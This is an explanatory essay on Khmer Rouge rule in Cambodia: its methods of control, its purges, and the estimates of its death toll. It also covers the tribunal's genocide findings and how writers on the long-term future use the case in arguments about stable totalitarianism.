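# Khmer Rouge Cambodia as a case in arguments about totalitarian risk

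## How the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia, and in what sense the rule was totalitarian

The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement led by Pol Pot, ruled Cambodia from 17 April 1975 to 7 January 1979 and named the state Democratic Kampuchea. Between a fifth and a quarter of the population died in that time. Writers concerned with humanity's long-term future cite this short-lived regime because few governments have tried to control so much of their subjects' lives. They also ask what would happen if such rule never ended.

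### From civil war to Democratic Kampuchea

Norodom Sihanouk, who gave up Cambodia's throne in 1955 to lead a political party, dominated the country until 1970. He called the country's left wing the "Khmers Rouges", or Red Khmers. In 1960, twenty-one communist militants from this left wing met in Phnom Penh, the capital, and adopted the statute of a party meant to be independent of the Vietnamese communists. This account of the party's rise follows the *Guide to the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia* (2025), in which the UN-backed tribunal that tried the surviving leaders summarises its findings.

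Saloth Sar, later known as Pol Pot, was the party's secretary from 1963. *Cleaning Up*, a London Review of Books review of the historian Ben Kiernan's *The Pol Pot Regime* (1996), recounts that he came from a farming family with connections at the royal court and had gone to Paris on a scholarship to train as a radio electrician. Nuon Chea was his deputy. Son Sen later headed the army's general staff, and Khieu Samphan, who had held office under Sihanouk, became head of state in 1976.

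The party was marginal until the Vietnam War reached Cambodia. In March 1969 the United States began bombing Vietnamese communist forces on Cambodian soil. A year later, while Sihanouk was in Moscow, the National Assembly removed him with the backing of his prime minister, Lon Nol, whose government became the Khmer Republic. In a radio broadcast from Beijing, Sihanouk responded by calling on Cambodians to join a resistance front. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had passed a draft of the speech to Pol Pot, who cut the references to socialism. By mid-1970 party members largely controlled the front that carried Sihanouk's name. By then, 35,000 to 40,000 Vietnamese communist troops had also opened offensives in the country and occupied much of the east.

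The Paris Peace Accords of January 1973 took the United States out of the fighting in Vietnam and freed its aircraft to bomb communist forces in Cambodia. The Khmer Rouge used the devastation to recruit. Shaw's *The Cambodian genocide 1977-79* quotes Kiernan's judgement that the revolution was indigenous but would not have won power without American economic and military destabilisation of the country. The final assault on Phnom Penh began on 1 January 1975, and the city fell on the morning of 17 April.

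### The methods of control

The Khmer Rouge began their rule by emptying Phnom Penh and other towns. In the days after the victory, their soldiers drove at least two million people out of Phnom Penh on the pretext of a temporary evacuation, and killed some of those who would not leave their homes. The ECCC found that the main purpose was to raise crop production and turn the population into worker-peasants. Locard (2005), in *State Violence in Democratic Kampuchea (1975–1979) and Retribution (1979–2004)*, argues instead that the Khmer Rouge were too few to control the cities, so they scattered the people they regarded as potential enemies. Both motives could have operated together, but Locard's better explains why the regime kept moving people after the towns were empty. The Khmer Rouge had already moved villagers by force and controlled their food in the areas they held during the civil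 war.

The state abolished money almost at once. It also seized private property, closed markets and stopped private transport. People who had just lost their homes could no longer buy food or pay for passage out, and nobody could supply either independently.

By the end of 1975 the regime had also collectivised eating. The cooperative, which replaced the village as the basic unit of life, took over farm animals, tools and cooking pots, and its members ate together from a common kitchen. This probably gave the regime more control for less effort than any of its other methods. A household with no pot or rice of its own could not feed itself for a week in hiding, and the official who handed out rations could punish people without a prison. Rations were very small. The leadership set grain targets that the ECCC calls unrealistic and wanted part of the crop for export, and it kept to these aims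 through drought and starvation.

The cooperatives also weakened the family. Locard describes special camps for children and separate work units for adolescents and young adults. The working day was long and often ended with a propaganda meeting at night. Traditional weddings disappeared along with other ceremonies. Separating families took away much of the privacy in which relatives might have spoken freely, and it put the young, whom the party hoped to remake, under the party's supervision.

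The regime then ranked the people it had gathered as Base People or New People. Base People were villagers who had lived under Khmer Rouge control before the victory. New People, also called "17 April people", had lived in the towns or taken refuge there. Locard compares the result to a rigid caste system. The division gave poor villagers a higher status than former townspeople. It also identified in advance the group the party expected to be disloyal, since those who failed to adjust to collective life, including sick people whom cadres accused of malingering, were mainly New People. The ranking affected survival. Kiernan estimates in *Pol Pot-regimen*, the Swedish translation of his history, that 29 per cent of New People died, against 16 per cent of Base People.

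The Khmer Rouge closed schools, universities, most hospitals and the monasteries. Closing the monasteries mattered at least as much as the other closures, because nearly everyone in the country was Buddhist. Cadres expelled monks from the pagodas, forced them to give up their robes and put the buildings to other uses, and the party banned worship, including the lighting of incense. According to a policy document of September 1975, 90 to 95 per cent of the monks would eventually be gone, and this "special layer" of society would cause no more worry. The party also replaced the usual calendar with one that had a rest day every ten days. By closing the schools and monasteries, it had removed the teachers and clergy who might have offered people another account of what was happening to them.

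People knew their rulers only by the name Angkar, "the Organization". The party did not announce its existence until September 1977. Real power lay with its Standing Committee, which met about once a week. Below it were zones, sectors, districts, subdistricts and villages, in descending order. Orders went down and reports went up one level at a time, and a sector could not write to the sector next to it. Only the Standing Committee had a picture of the whole country, and lower officials could not easily share what they knew with each other. The 1976 constitution provided for an assembly, which the ECCC describes as a façade, and for a judiciary that never functioned.

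The leadership also cut communications with the outside world, apart from the link through Beijing, and admitted the first independent Western observers only in December 1978. One of them, the British academic Malcolm Caldwell, kept a diary that Kiernan later used. Caldwell noted that a guide would appear and politely call back any visitor who lagged behind or stepped aside. When the visitors asked about two senior officials, who had both been dead since June, their host said he would have to find out.

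### Prisons and purges

The Khmer Rouge enforced their rule through more than 200 security centres. Officials sent lesser offenders to political instruction and hard labour, and executed serious enemies, which they called "smashing". Most prisoners were men of working age. In the files of 475 inmates from one district prison, Locard found only 44 women. S-21, in Phnom Penh, was at the top of the system. The tribunal established that at least 11,742 people died there, and the *London Review of Books* essay puts the number sent there at more than fourteen thousand.

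S-21 existed to produce confessions, which drove the purges. In April 1976 a grenade exploded near the Royal Palace, and leaflets critical of the party appeared. The security service arrested hundreds of people and tortured them until they named accomplices, then arrested the accomplices and did the same to them. The ECCC's list of victims shows how quickly the accusations reached senior officials. Yim Sambath, a platoon deputy responsible for the place where the grenade went off, implicated Chan Chakrei, the secretary of his division. Both men implicated Ney Sarann, who ran the Northeast Zone.

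Locard sorts the victims by the order in which the regime reached them. The first were "enemies of the past", who included officers and officials of earlier governments, merchants, professionals and leading monks. Next were people who could not or would not fit into the collective order, and then the party's own members, whom it killed for what they might become. The Khmer Rouge began hunting down Khmer Republic officials within days of taking Phnom Penh. In 1977 the party purged Koy Thuon, the minister of commerce, and then his successor. In 1978 it purged a deputy prime minister, a former chairman of S-21 and the official who ran the offices of Pol Pot and Nuon Chea. Sao Phim, the head of the East Zone, killed himself before he could be captured, during a purge that helped bring down the regime.

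The purges did great damage to the leadership. They destroyed four of the eight leaders whom the ECCC names as attending the June 1974 meeting that decided on the final assault on Phnom Penh. Five of the six original zones lost a serving or former secretary. By then guilt had little bearing on who was purged, and the tribunal's appeal judges wrote of a reign of terror in which "no discernible criteria applied" to the choice of victims. Obedience cannot protect an official in such a system, because the next confession may contain his name whatever he has done. He can at least avoid being seen with colleagues, and that isolation suited the centre.

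### Testing the word "totalitarian"

Totalitarianism is rule that seeks to control all public and private life in the name of an ideology. An authoritarian government may be just as unwilling to share power and just as ready to jail its opponents, but it leaves some of private life alone. Cambodia had recently had such a government under Sihanouk. Locard calls it a one-party state, and it persecuted the left, but people still went to the pagoda, sold their rice and ate at home with their children.

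Democratic Kampuchea clearly fits the definition by its aims. It set out to abolish trade, religion and the private household in order to create a society it had described in advance. Locard goes further, judging that the regime, "along with perhaps North Korea", can count as "the ultimate twentieth-century paradigm of the totalitarian state". His reasons are that a small clique with a sense of messianic mission took the state by violence, came to control every aspect of social and private life, kept records on everyone, and wanted to govern people's inner thoughts.

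Kiernan reached a similar verdict from a different reading of the regime's ideology. In the conclusion of *The Pol Pot Regime*, which draws on interviews with more than 500 refugees, he wrote that Democratic Kampuchea, poor as it was, "probably exerted more power over its citizens than any state in world history." The *London Review of Books* essay and Shaw both quote this sentence. Nobody has a scale for checking such a large claim, but it is most persuasive if power means being able to decide where people live, what they eat, whom they live with and whether they survive. Richer dictatorships have watched their subjects more closely, but few have controlled the daily food of almost the whole population.

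The regime ruled with hardly any technology. Orders and reports went by telegram, letter and shortwave radio, and only a few of the highest officials had a telephone. Executioners generally killed with a blow to the back of the neck, because bullets were valuable and shots could be heard from far away. Locard puts the revolutionary army at about 80,000 soldiers at the time of its victory, or roughly one for every hundred Cambodians. A force that small could not have watched millions of people in cities with shops, telephones and back streets, but it could control them once it had split them into work groups in open country, where food came from one kitchen and strangers were easy to spot.

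Control in this sense did not extend to what people thought and felt. Shaw quotes Kiernan's finding that peasants could only "curse inwardly", and that surviving families, though physically separated, "were emotionally preserved". People still cared about the relatives whom the party wanted them to forget. Cham communities, Cambodia's Muslim minority, rebelled when the regime suppressed their religion. Other people escaped across the borders. Kiernan counts half a million refugees by late 1978, 400,000 of them in Vietnam and the rest in Thailand, but the Vietnam figure is a poor measure of escapes because it presumably includes ethnic Vietnamese whom the regime had expelled.

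The leaders also had poor information about the effects of their orders. This is a fairly safe inference from the regime's structure, because the Standing Committee depended on reports from subordinates who had good reason to fear blame, and it had closed the channels through which anyone else could have corrected them. It could move a district's population within days and still not get the harvest it had ordered. The regime sought total control and came close to it in much of daily life, but it did not achieve it over people's beliefs or rice production.

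### Peasants, race and communism

Some historians have doubted that the centre had as much control as Locard and Kiernan suppose. Michael Vickery stressed how much conditions varied from region to region, and he saw the revolution as essentially a peasant one. *Apocalypse 1975-79* (Jarvis, 1996) summarises his view as being that the peasants pulled the revolution in an anti-Marxist direction. If he is right, much of the violence came from below, from rural resentment of the towns, and the account of a few men remaking a society by decree needs correcting.

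The Khmer Rouge's organisation gives some support to the view that their rule varied by region. Until July 1975 the zone secretaries commanded the armed forces, and every level of the administration ran security centres. How a cooperative fared could well have depended on who controlled the district. Kiernan, who had once shared the peasant-revolution view, himself describes the period zone by zone.

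Kiernan nevertheless came to reject Vickery's thesis. According to ThingsAsian's *The Schizophrenic State*, he grants that the Khmer Rouge had "widespread peasant support" in 1975 but argues that their methods later alienated nearly all ethnic Khmer peasants. It is hard to call the revolution the peasants' own when it took their animals, kitchens and children. The two accounts are closer on regional differences than they look. One of Kiernan's main themes is the centre's unceasing struggle for domination from the top, which implies that the zones had some independence to lose. Variation among the zones is evidence against complete central control in 1975, but weaker evidence against it by 1978, when five of the six zones had been purged at the top.

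Historians have also disagreed about the regime's ideology. Jarvis reports that David Chandler regarded the Khmer Rouge as the "purest and most thoroughgoing Marxist-Leninist movement", and the leaders themselves called theirs the number one communist state. Hinton (2023) notes in *Was Cambodia's Khmer Rouge Tribunal Worth the Effort?* that they launched a "Super Great Leap Forward" meant to outdo Maoist China. Kiernan argues instead that "Khmer Rouge conceptions of race overshadowed those of class". In his account, the regime wanted a racially pure Khmer nation and chose its victims more out of hatred of Vietnam than on the basis of class theory.

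Chandler, in *Epitaph for the Khmer Rouge*, argues that "a programmatic racist element was lacking" in Khmer Rouge rule because Khmers mostly killed other Khmers. He is right that most victims were Khmer, but the tribunal later found policies against the Vietnamese and the Cham that don't follow from a doctrine about class, which makes his claim hard to sustain as it stands. The judges found that the regime first deported the Vietnamese and then, from April 1977, set out to destroy those who remained, and that it treated Vietnamese ethnicity as inherited through the mother. They also found that it committed genocide against the Cham.

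The harder cases are the ethnic Khmers whom the regime condemned as "Khmer bodies with Vietnamese minds". Kiernan can cite the phrase as evidence that racial thinking had spread even to the killing of the majority, but it could equally well be an insult for political suspects whose ancestry nobody questioned. The ECCC's description of the regime's aim, an "atheistic and homogenous Khmer society of worker-peasants", combines class and nation, and the evidence does not really allow us to separate them. Race explains the fate of the minorities better than communism does, but the communist programme is a plainer source for the cooperatives and the abolition of money, through which the regime reached the majority of Cambodians.

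Chandler attributes the deaths of that majority to economic programmes that could not work, which the leaders imposed and carried out ineptly. In his account, the programmes ruined hundreds of thousands of people who had no connection with one another. When the programmes failed, the leaders blamed political enemies, "a constantly changing category", and killed them as well. Chandler finds no master plan of the Nazi kind behind the deaths.

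## How many people died, and what the figures measure

Chandler's account of ruinous programmes followed by political killing does not establish how many people died from each. The Khmer Rouge kept no national register of deaths, and Cambodia held no full census between 1962 and 1998, so every figure is an estimate. Most researchers estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected had the regime not taken power. Sharp, in *Counting Hell*, uses pre-war death rates to put that expected number at roughly 500,000.

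The total also depends on the dates chosen. In *The boundaries of genocide*, the demographer Heuveline (2015) counts only deaths between 17 April 1975 and 7 January 1979. This excludes deaths from the civil war and from the famine later in 1979, although Khmer Rouge policies did much to cause that famine.

### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers began by asking survivors which of their relatives had died. They worked out a death rate for each social group and applied it to the group's size in 1975. Kiernan used about 500 interviews, and the political scientist Stephen Heder used about 1,000. The demographer Marek Sliwinski collected about 1,260 between 1989 and 1991, roughly half inside Cambodia. Their estimates range from 1.5 million to almost 1.9 million excess deaths.

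A family with no survivors cannot appear in such a survey. Sharp points out that families with many survivors are also more likely to be interviewed than families with few. Suppose that, of two families of ten, one lost eight members and the other lost nobody. The true death rate is 40 per cent, but if all twelve survivors reported their own family's rate, the average would be 13 per cent, because ten of them belong to the family that lost nobody. The example is extreme, but the Khmer Rouge did pursue the relatives of their enemies, and Sliwinski's data show deaths clustering within families. Testimony therefore probably gives too low a figure.

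Demographers can estimate the deaths without relying on memory by comparing the population before and after the regime, but a small percentage error in either population becomes a large percentage error in the difference. Vickery put the population at 7.1 million in April 1975 and at more than 6.7 million in early 1979, and calculated 740,800 excess deaths. Kiernan's starting figure is almost 800,000 higher, a gap larger than Vickery's whole death toll. Even Pol Pot gave a higher figure than Vickery, 800,000, according to Country Studies' *Revolutionary Terror*.

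Mass graves are the third kind of evidence. By 2004 the Documentation Center of Cambodia, a research institute in Phnom Penh, had mapped 20,442 of them and estimated that they held 1,112,829 bodies. In The Phnom Penh Post in 2000, Craig Etcheson described the bodies counted by then as execution victims. Since surveys suggested executions caused only 30 to 50 per cent of deaths, he thought the full toll might approach three million.

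Kiernan (2003), in *The Demography of Genocide in Southeast Asia*, rejects this calculation because nobody had exhumed all the graves or established how the people in them died. A grave that contains executed prisoners may also contain prisoners who starved. He is right that the count is too uncertain to multiply by two or three, but it is still useful evidence of large-scale execution because nearly all the graves lie at or near security centres. In *Khmer Rouge Victim Numbers, Estimating*, Etcheson adds that the count matches Heuveline's early estimate of 1.1 million violent deaths, which was derived from electoral rolls.

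### Kiernan's two calculations

Kiernan's 2003 article estimates the national death toll by subtracting the actual population from a projected one. He takes a United Nations estimate of 7.89 million people in mid-1974 and carries it forward to about 8.04 million in April 1975. The new regime soon expelled some 150,000 ethnic Vietnamese, which leaves 7.894 million. He assumes that births would have exceeded normal deaths by 1 per cent a year, which gives a projected population of 8,214,528 for early 1979. Judith Banister and Paige Johnson had worked back from a 1980 government count to estimate the actual population at 6.36 million at the end of 1978. The difference is about 1.85 million people.

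The estimated loss depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. It would be about 1.53 million with no natural growth and nearly 2.2 million with growth of 2 per cent a year. Kiernan's 1 per cent is a guess at how far harsh conditions reduced births. The calculation also does not separately account for people who fled after the first expulsions, so some of the missing may have been alive in Thailand or Vietnam.

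His other figure, 1.671 million, comes from adding up estimated losses community by community. The interviews were his main guide to the death rates, and Sharp reproduces the full breakdown, condensed here:

| Community | Population, April 1975 | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Khmer, Base People | 4,500,000 | 675,000 | 15% |
| Khmer, New People | 2,600,000 | 650,000 | 25% |
| Chinese | 430,000 | 215,000 | 50% |
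| Cham | 250,000 | 90,000 | 36% |
| Vietnamese remaining | 20,000 | 20,000 | 100% |
| Thai, Lao and upland minorities | 90,000 | 21,000 | 23% |
| Total | 7,890,000 | 1,671,000 | 21% |

Kiernan's total is less exact than it looks, because most of the death rates behind it are round numbers. If the towns held more refugees in 1975 than he supposes, more people should be counted as New People, who died at a higher rate. Sharp calculates that four million New People instead of three million would raise the toll to about 1.77 million.

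Kiernan concludes that between 1.671 and 1.871 million people died, or 21 to 24 per cent of the 1975 population. The upper figure is Sliwinski's. Because the range is only the gap between two researchers' best estimates, we can learn little from it about how wrong both might be.

### Heuveline's simulations

Heuveline tried to measure that uncertainty. His starting point is the balancing equation of population change, which holds for any country because people can enter a population only by birth or immigration and leave it only by death or emigration:

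N₂ = N₁ + B − D + I − O

N₁ and N₂ are the populations at the beginning and end of a period, B is births, D is deaths, I is immigrants and O is emigrants. If C is the number of deaths expected in normal conditions, the excess deaths, E, are whatever remains:

E = N₁ − N₂ + B − C + I − O

None of these quantities is known exactly for Cambodia. Heuveline therefore projected the population forward from the 1962 census to April 1975 and backward from the 1998 census to January 1979, by sex and five-year age group. He identified 47 uncertain parameters: 18 for the forward projection, 24 for the backward one and five for the years between. For each, he specified a range of plausible values and how likely they were. For example, he let excess deaths in the civil war range from 50,000 to 250,000, and emigration in 1975–78 from 100,000 to 300,000.

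A computer then drew values at random to produce 100 versions of the 1975 population and 100 versions of the 1979 population. Pairing each 1975 version with each 1979 version gave 10,000 simulated death tolls. The median was 1.90 million excess deaths, and 95 per cent of the results fell between 1.20 and 2.76 million. Fewer than 1 per cent were below one million, and fewer than 1 per cent above three million.

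The interval is wide mainly because so little is known about the country's population after five years of war. Heuveline's 95 per cent interval for the population in April 1975 runs from 7.62 to 8.75 million. He also acknowledges that the ranges he fed into the model involve some subjective judgement. But his median is close to Kiernan's subtraction, and the simulations make Vickery's total very unlikely. In the simulations, the familiar range of "one to two million" has only a 60 per cent chance of containing the true figure, while the narrower range of 1.5 to 2.25 million has a 69 per cent chance.

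Heuveline separated violent deaths from the rest by age and sex. Hunger and disease kill the old and the very young in fairly predictable proportions, so he used mortality tables for very unhealthy populations to estimate how many deaths hunger and disease could explain. His median estimate of the remaining deaths, most of them male, was 1.09 million, with a 95 per cent interval of 728,000 to 1.46 million. This figure would include soldiers who died fighting Vietnam, so it is not quite a count of executions. He may also have undercounted violent deaths among women, because he attributed as many deaths to natural causes as he plausibly could.

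The tribunal's experts, Ewa Tabeau and They Kheam, estimated that 1.75 to 2.2 million people died, 800,000 to 1.3 million of them violently (O'Toole 2010, *KRT releases demographic survey results*). Their totals are similar to those of Kiernan and Heuveline, but the experts drew partly on earlier studies, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than a new survey would have been.

The much higher official count of 3,314,768 came from the government that Vietnam installed after the invasion. Its researchers went from house to house in the early 1980s, asked who had died and added up the answers. A man's parents and his wife's parents could both report his death, and his body could be counted again when officials opened a mass grave. The researchers made no proper correction for these duplicates. Families with no survivors would have been missing from the count, but even so the total is too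 high to be credible. Subtracting 3.3 million from Kiernan's projected population leaves fewer than five million Cambodians in early 1979, whereas Heuveline's interval for that date is 6.10 to 6.64 million.

### The claim that the regime murdered a quarter of the population

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours writes that the Khmer Rouge "murdered" a quarter of Cambodia's people, and UN News (2022) reported that nearly a quarter "was killed". The fraction is a little high but defensible. Heuveline's median toll is about 23 per cent of his median population for April 1975. He prefers to divide by everyone at risk, including children born under the regime, because some of those children are among the dead. That lowers the share to 21.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 13.4 to 29.8. Dividing his toll by the 7.3 million people the CIA assumed for 1975 would give 26 per cent, but the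 reconstruction that produced his toll makes that population improbable.

The word "murdered" is harder to defend if it means that someone shot or clubbed the victims to death. Heuveline's median for violent deaths is about 12 per cent of the population at risk. Most other researchers put the violent share lower. Heuveline (2001), in *The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises*, found that these researchers generally attributed a third to a half of excess deaths to execution. Hunger, disease and exhaustion killed the others. Often no single cause can be identified, as when an exhausted, starving labourer caught malaria and died.

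Whether the regime killed these people too depends on what its leaders caused and what they knew. The Cambodian word *turaphik* means a famine brought on by flood or drought. According to *Justice and Starvation in Cambodia*, survivors usually say *bong-ot* instead, which means to starve someone or withhold food. Former leaders blamed drought, foreign interference and local officials. They had inherited an emergency. Official records show that rice production fell by 84 per cent between 1970 and 1975. Some Cambodians would probably have gone hungry whoever won the war, but if excess deaths are measured against ordinary mortality, all the resulting deaths are attributed to the Khmer Rouge.

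The Khmer Rouge government expelled the foreign aid organisations and banned private gardens and foraging. It demanded three tonnes of rice per hectare, nearly triple the existing yield, and based each zone's deliveries on that target instead of the actual harvest. The ban on foraging is especially hard to excuse as a planning error, because it stopped hungry people from finding food that the state did not have to supply. In August 1976 Pol Pot told a meeting that workers in some regions "became tired" from labouring everywhere at once, and proposed reclassifying the fields to solve the problem. *Justice and Starvation in Cambodia* acknowledges that no single document proves the leaders knew of a nationwide famine, but concludes from the evidence as a whole that they knew and continued.

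The tribunal accepted a similar argument for a group of cooperatives, two dams and an airfield. It applied a standard called *dolus eventualis*, under which a person can be guilty of murder if he foresaw that his conduct would probably kill and accepted that result. The ECCC's *Transcript of Appeal Judgment* (2022) records that the appeal judges upheld findings of murder for deaths from starvation and working conditions. Prosecutors had also charged extermination at the cooperatives and worksites, but the trial judges did not include it among the crimes they found there.

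Many of the deaths from hunger and overwork can reasonably be called killings, and some were legally murder. However, the judges did not examine the whole country, and excess deaths include some that perhaps nobody in authority foresaw. It is therefore more accurate to write that Khmer Rouge rule caused the deaths of between a fifth and a quarter of Cambodians, perhaps half of them by violence.

### Severity by share and by number

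These totals are extreme chiefly in proportion to Cambodia's population. Heuveline estimates that life expectancy at birth fell from nearly 50 years before the regime to about 8 for males and 17 for females. He also compares the toll with war deaths worldwide, which averaged 378,000 a year between 1985 and 1994. At that rate, war would have killed 1.4 million people worldwide during Khmer Rouge rule, fewer than his median estimate for Cambodia alone.

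New World Encyclopedia's *Khmer Rouge* describes the regime as one of the most lethal of the twentieth century by share of population. That is safer than calling it the deadliest, because Kiernan finds a comparable loss in East Timor after Indonesia invaded in 1975. About 150,000 people died there by 1980, and an estimated toll of 170,000 by the end of 1981 would be 24 to 26 per cent of the population. Indonesia was a foreign occupier, however, and among governments ruling their own country, Democratic Kampuchea ranks at or near the top by share of population lost.

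The Cambodian toll is far lower than the Soviet or Chinese toll in absolute numbers. Rummel's *Death by Government* (1994) attributes 61.9 million killings to the Soviet Union, 35.2 million to Communist China and 2.0 million to the Khmer Rouge. Historians who have used the Soviet archives generally reach much lower figures for the Soviet Union, but even a tenth of Rummel's figure would be about three times the Cambodian toll. China had more than half a billion people, so 35.2 million deaths would be a much smaller share of its population than Cambodia lost.

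### Which killings were genocide

The 1948 Genocide Convention covers acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. It does not protect political groups or social classes. Most of the dead were ethnic Khmer, about four in five by Kiernan's figures, and the tribunal did not convict anyone of genocide for killing them.

In 2018 the trial judges convicted Nuon Chea of genocide against the Vietnamese and the Cham. They convicted Khieu Samphan of genocide against the Vietnamese only. NTD's *Last 2 Surviving Former Khmer Rouge Leaders Found Guilty of Genocide* reports that they acquitted him of genocide against the Cham for lack of evidence. Nuon Chea died before the appeal judges could rule on his case. They upheld Khieu Samphan's genocide conviction in 2022, according to *Introductory Note to Case 002/02 Against Khieu Samphan* (Ciorciari,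 2022).

The tribunal's demographers put the death rate at 36 per cent for the Cham and nearly 100 per cent for the Vietnamese who remained, compared with 18.7 per cent for the Khmer. A prosecutor said these figures spoke for themselves. They match Kiernan's exactly and probably come from him. His Cham figure depends on a disputed starting population, which he estimates at about 250,000 in 1975, based on a 1955 electoral roll. Vickery had suggested 191,000, with some 11,000 deaths, while the Cham researcher Ysa Osman proposed 700,000, with at least 500,000 deaths. Kiernan's estimate has the best documentary support, since older counts consistently put the Cham at about 3 per cent of the population.

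Even a reliable death rate cannot establish intent. In Kiernan's table, half the Chinese died, a higher proportion than among the Cham, but the Chinese lived in the towns and suffered as New People, and the tribunal tried no one for genocide of the Chinese. The way officials chose their victims is stronger evidence of intent. The ECCC's *Summary of Judgement in Case 002/02* (2018) describes officials at Trea Village, a security centre in the East Zone, checking which prisoners were Cham, executing those they identified and sparing the others.

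By Kiernan's count, the Cham and the remaining Vietnamese together made up less than 7 per cent of the dead. The tribunal treated the killing of ethnic Khmer mainly as crimes against humanity, including murder, extermination and political persecution. Unlike genocide, these crimes do not require an intent to destroy an ethnic or religious group, but they carried the same maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

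## How writers on the long-term future use the case

Writers on humanity's long-term future use Khmer Rouge Cambodia to ask how much worse things would be if a regime of this kind never ended. Most of them accept some form of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, so they care about how long a tyranny lasts as well as how many people it kills.

### Lock-in, stable totalitarianism and dystopia

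Lock-in means that institutions or values become extremely hard to change for a very long time. It could in principle be benign, for instance if a ban on slavery became impossible to reverse. Stable totalitarianism is a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries, for millennia or forever.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses a broader term, "unrecoverable dystopia", for a surviving civilisation locked into a terrible form with little or no value. He classes it with extinction as an existential catastrophe because in both cases humanity permanently loses most of what it might have achieved. He distinguishes three kinds by who wants the resulting world. In an undesired dystopia, hardly anyone wants that world, but people cannot coordinate to change it, perhaps because competition punishes any society that tries. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes its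 wishes on everyone else. In a desired dystopia, most people want the world they have but are badly mistaken about what they are giving up.

Democratic Kampuchea most resembles an enforced dystopia. A small leadership imposed the cooperatives and common kitchens on the whole country, and by Kiernan's account it lost the support of nearly all the peasants who had once backed it. In its last year, the regime also partly resembled an undesired dystopia. The purges threatened many of the officials who carried them out, and some of these officials would presumably have stopped the killing if they could have trusted one another. "Enforced" is still the better label because the Standing Committee could have ended the purges with an order.

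"Unrecoverable" does not fit Cambodia, because the regime fell in under four years and the country had more than 11 million people by the 1998 census. Cambodia was also too small to threaten humanity's future, with about one in five hundred of the world's people in 1975. When Ord discusses enforced dystopia, his examples are Hitler and Stalin, whose regimes kept extreme control over their citizens while growing into imperial powers. The Khmer Rouge had that kind of control but did not become an imperial power.

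### What they take from Cambodia

The case appears most prominently in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile of the problem for people choosing careers. The profile opens with the Khmer Rouge's four years in power and the quarter of the population they killed. It lists other atrocities of totalitarian regimes, including the Holocaust and the Great Leap Forward, and puts the combined death toll in the tens of millions, perhaps more than 100 million. Cambodia is one of the smaller cases by number of deaths, but it probably comes first because no other atrocity on the list killed so large a share of a country's population so quickly. The profile mentions the Khmer Rouge again only as one of several regimes that fell to military defeat.

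William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of 80,000 Hours, seems to have had a different purpose in writing about Cambodia in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Schliesser (2022), in a critical review titled *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, notes that the book mentions Pol Pot along with Hitler, Mao and Pope Innocent III, who launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The endnotes to the third chapter, on moral change, cite Locard's article and Philip Short's biography of Pol Pot a few notes after one on the extermination of the Cathars. MacAskill probably means that rulers have helped to decide which beliefs survive by killing the people who held the others.

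Catharism died out after Pope Innocent III's crusade and the later persecution, but most Cambodians are Buddhists again today. The Khmer Rouge suppressed Buddhism violently, but only for a few years. To eliminate it, they would probably have needed to rule until the people who remembered it had died. Cambodia therefore supports the claim that rulers will try to make a society's values permanent by force, but gives some reason to doubt that they can do it quickly.

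MacAskill's fourth chapter is about lock-in, and 80,000 Hours takes from it examples of rulers who tried to escape death. Several Chinese emperors drank supposed elixirs of immortality, and Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, spent public money on longevity research and received blood transfusions from young Koreans. These rulers illustrate a wish for permanence more obviously than Pol Pot does, because his party rushed to remake society and put little effort into making its own rule last.

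Schliesser objects that MacAskill always presents political violence as negative and shows little theoretical interest in how it helps end bad institutions. His main example is slavery, where he thinks MacAskill gives too much credit to moral campaigners and too little to revolts and wars. The objection also applies to Cambodia. The Khmer Rouge imposed their values through violence, but violence, by an invading army, also removed them from power, which no moral campaign inside the country could have done.

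In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and his co-authors use the case as evidence about fanaticism, a state of mind they define by three traits: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. They illustrate this certainty with a Khmer Rouge slogan, "Angkar is an organization that cannot make mistakes". They also name Pol Pot, with Stalin, Mao and Hitler, among leaders of fanatical movements who had strongly "dark" personality traits, such as narcissism and psychopathy. The slogan is good evidence of the dogmatism they describe, but the claim about Pol Pot's personality is weaker because they offer no evidence about him in particular.

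Althaus and colleagues rank the ten worst atrocities since 1800 by number of deaths, and Cambodia's death toll is much too small for their table. Even the Napoleonic Wars, with about six million dead, miss the table, though Althaus and colleagues think they would probably enter it if deaths were adjusted for the size of the world's population at the time. That adjustment would not bring in Cambodia, whose dead were roughly one in two thousand of the people then alive worldwide. The share of the country's own population that died is still a sensible measure of how much damage rulers can do to people under their control, and it is relevant here because the fear is that such rulers might one day control everyone.

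### Would a longer tyranny do more harm?

The argument from past regimes to a permanent one has roughly these steps:

1. Totalitarian regimes that lasted only years or decades have done extreme harm.
2. A regime that lasted longer would do more.
3. New technology could remove the forces that have ended such regimes.
4. A totalitarian regime that ruled all or much of the world for ever could therefore be as bad as extinction.

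Cambodia is strong evidence that a brief regime can do extreme harm, but much weaker evidence about what happens as a regime gets older. 80,000 Hours is cautious about duration, writing that the longer such states last, "the more harm they could potentially do". A rough calculation, which none of these writers makes, shows why the caution is needed.

Heuveline's median of about 1.9 million excess deaths over 3.73 years comes to roughly 510,000 a year. At that pace, and without births, a population of 8.1 million would be gone in about 16 years. If the regime had instead kept killing the same share of the remaining population each year, the population would have halved about every ten years, and fewer than 10,000 people would have remained after a century. Births would have slowed the decline without stopping it, because the highest rate of natural growth that Kiernan considered was 2 per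 cent a year, while excess deaths were 6 or 7 per cent of the population a year.

No regime could rule as the Khmer Rouge did for a thousand years, because rulers need people to grow food and serve in the army. A lasting tyranny would have to kill far more slowly. The Cambodian figures show how intense the harm can become, but they cannot simply be multiplied to estimate the harm from a longer period of rule.

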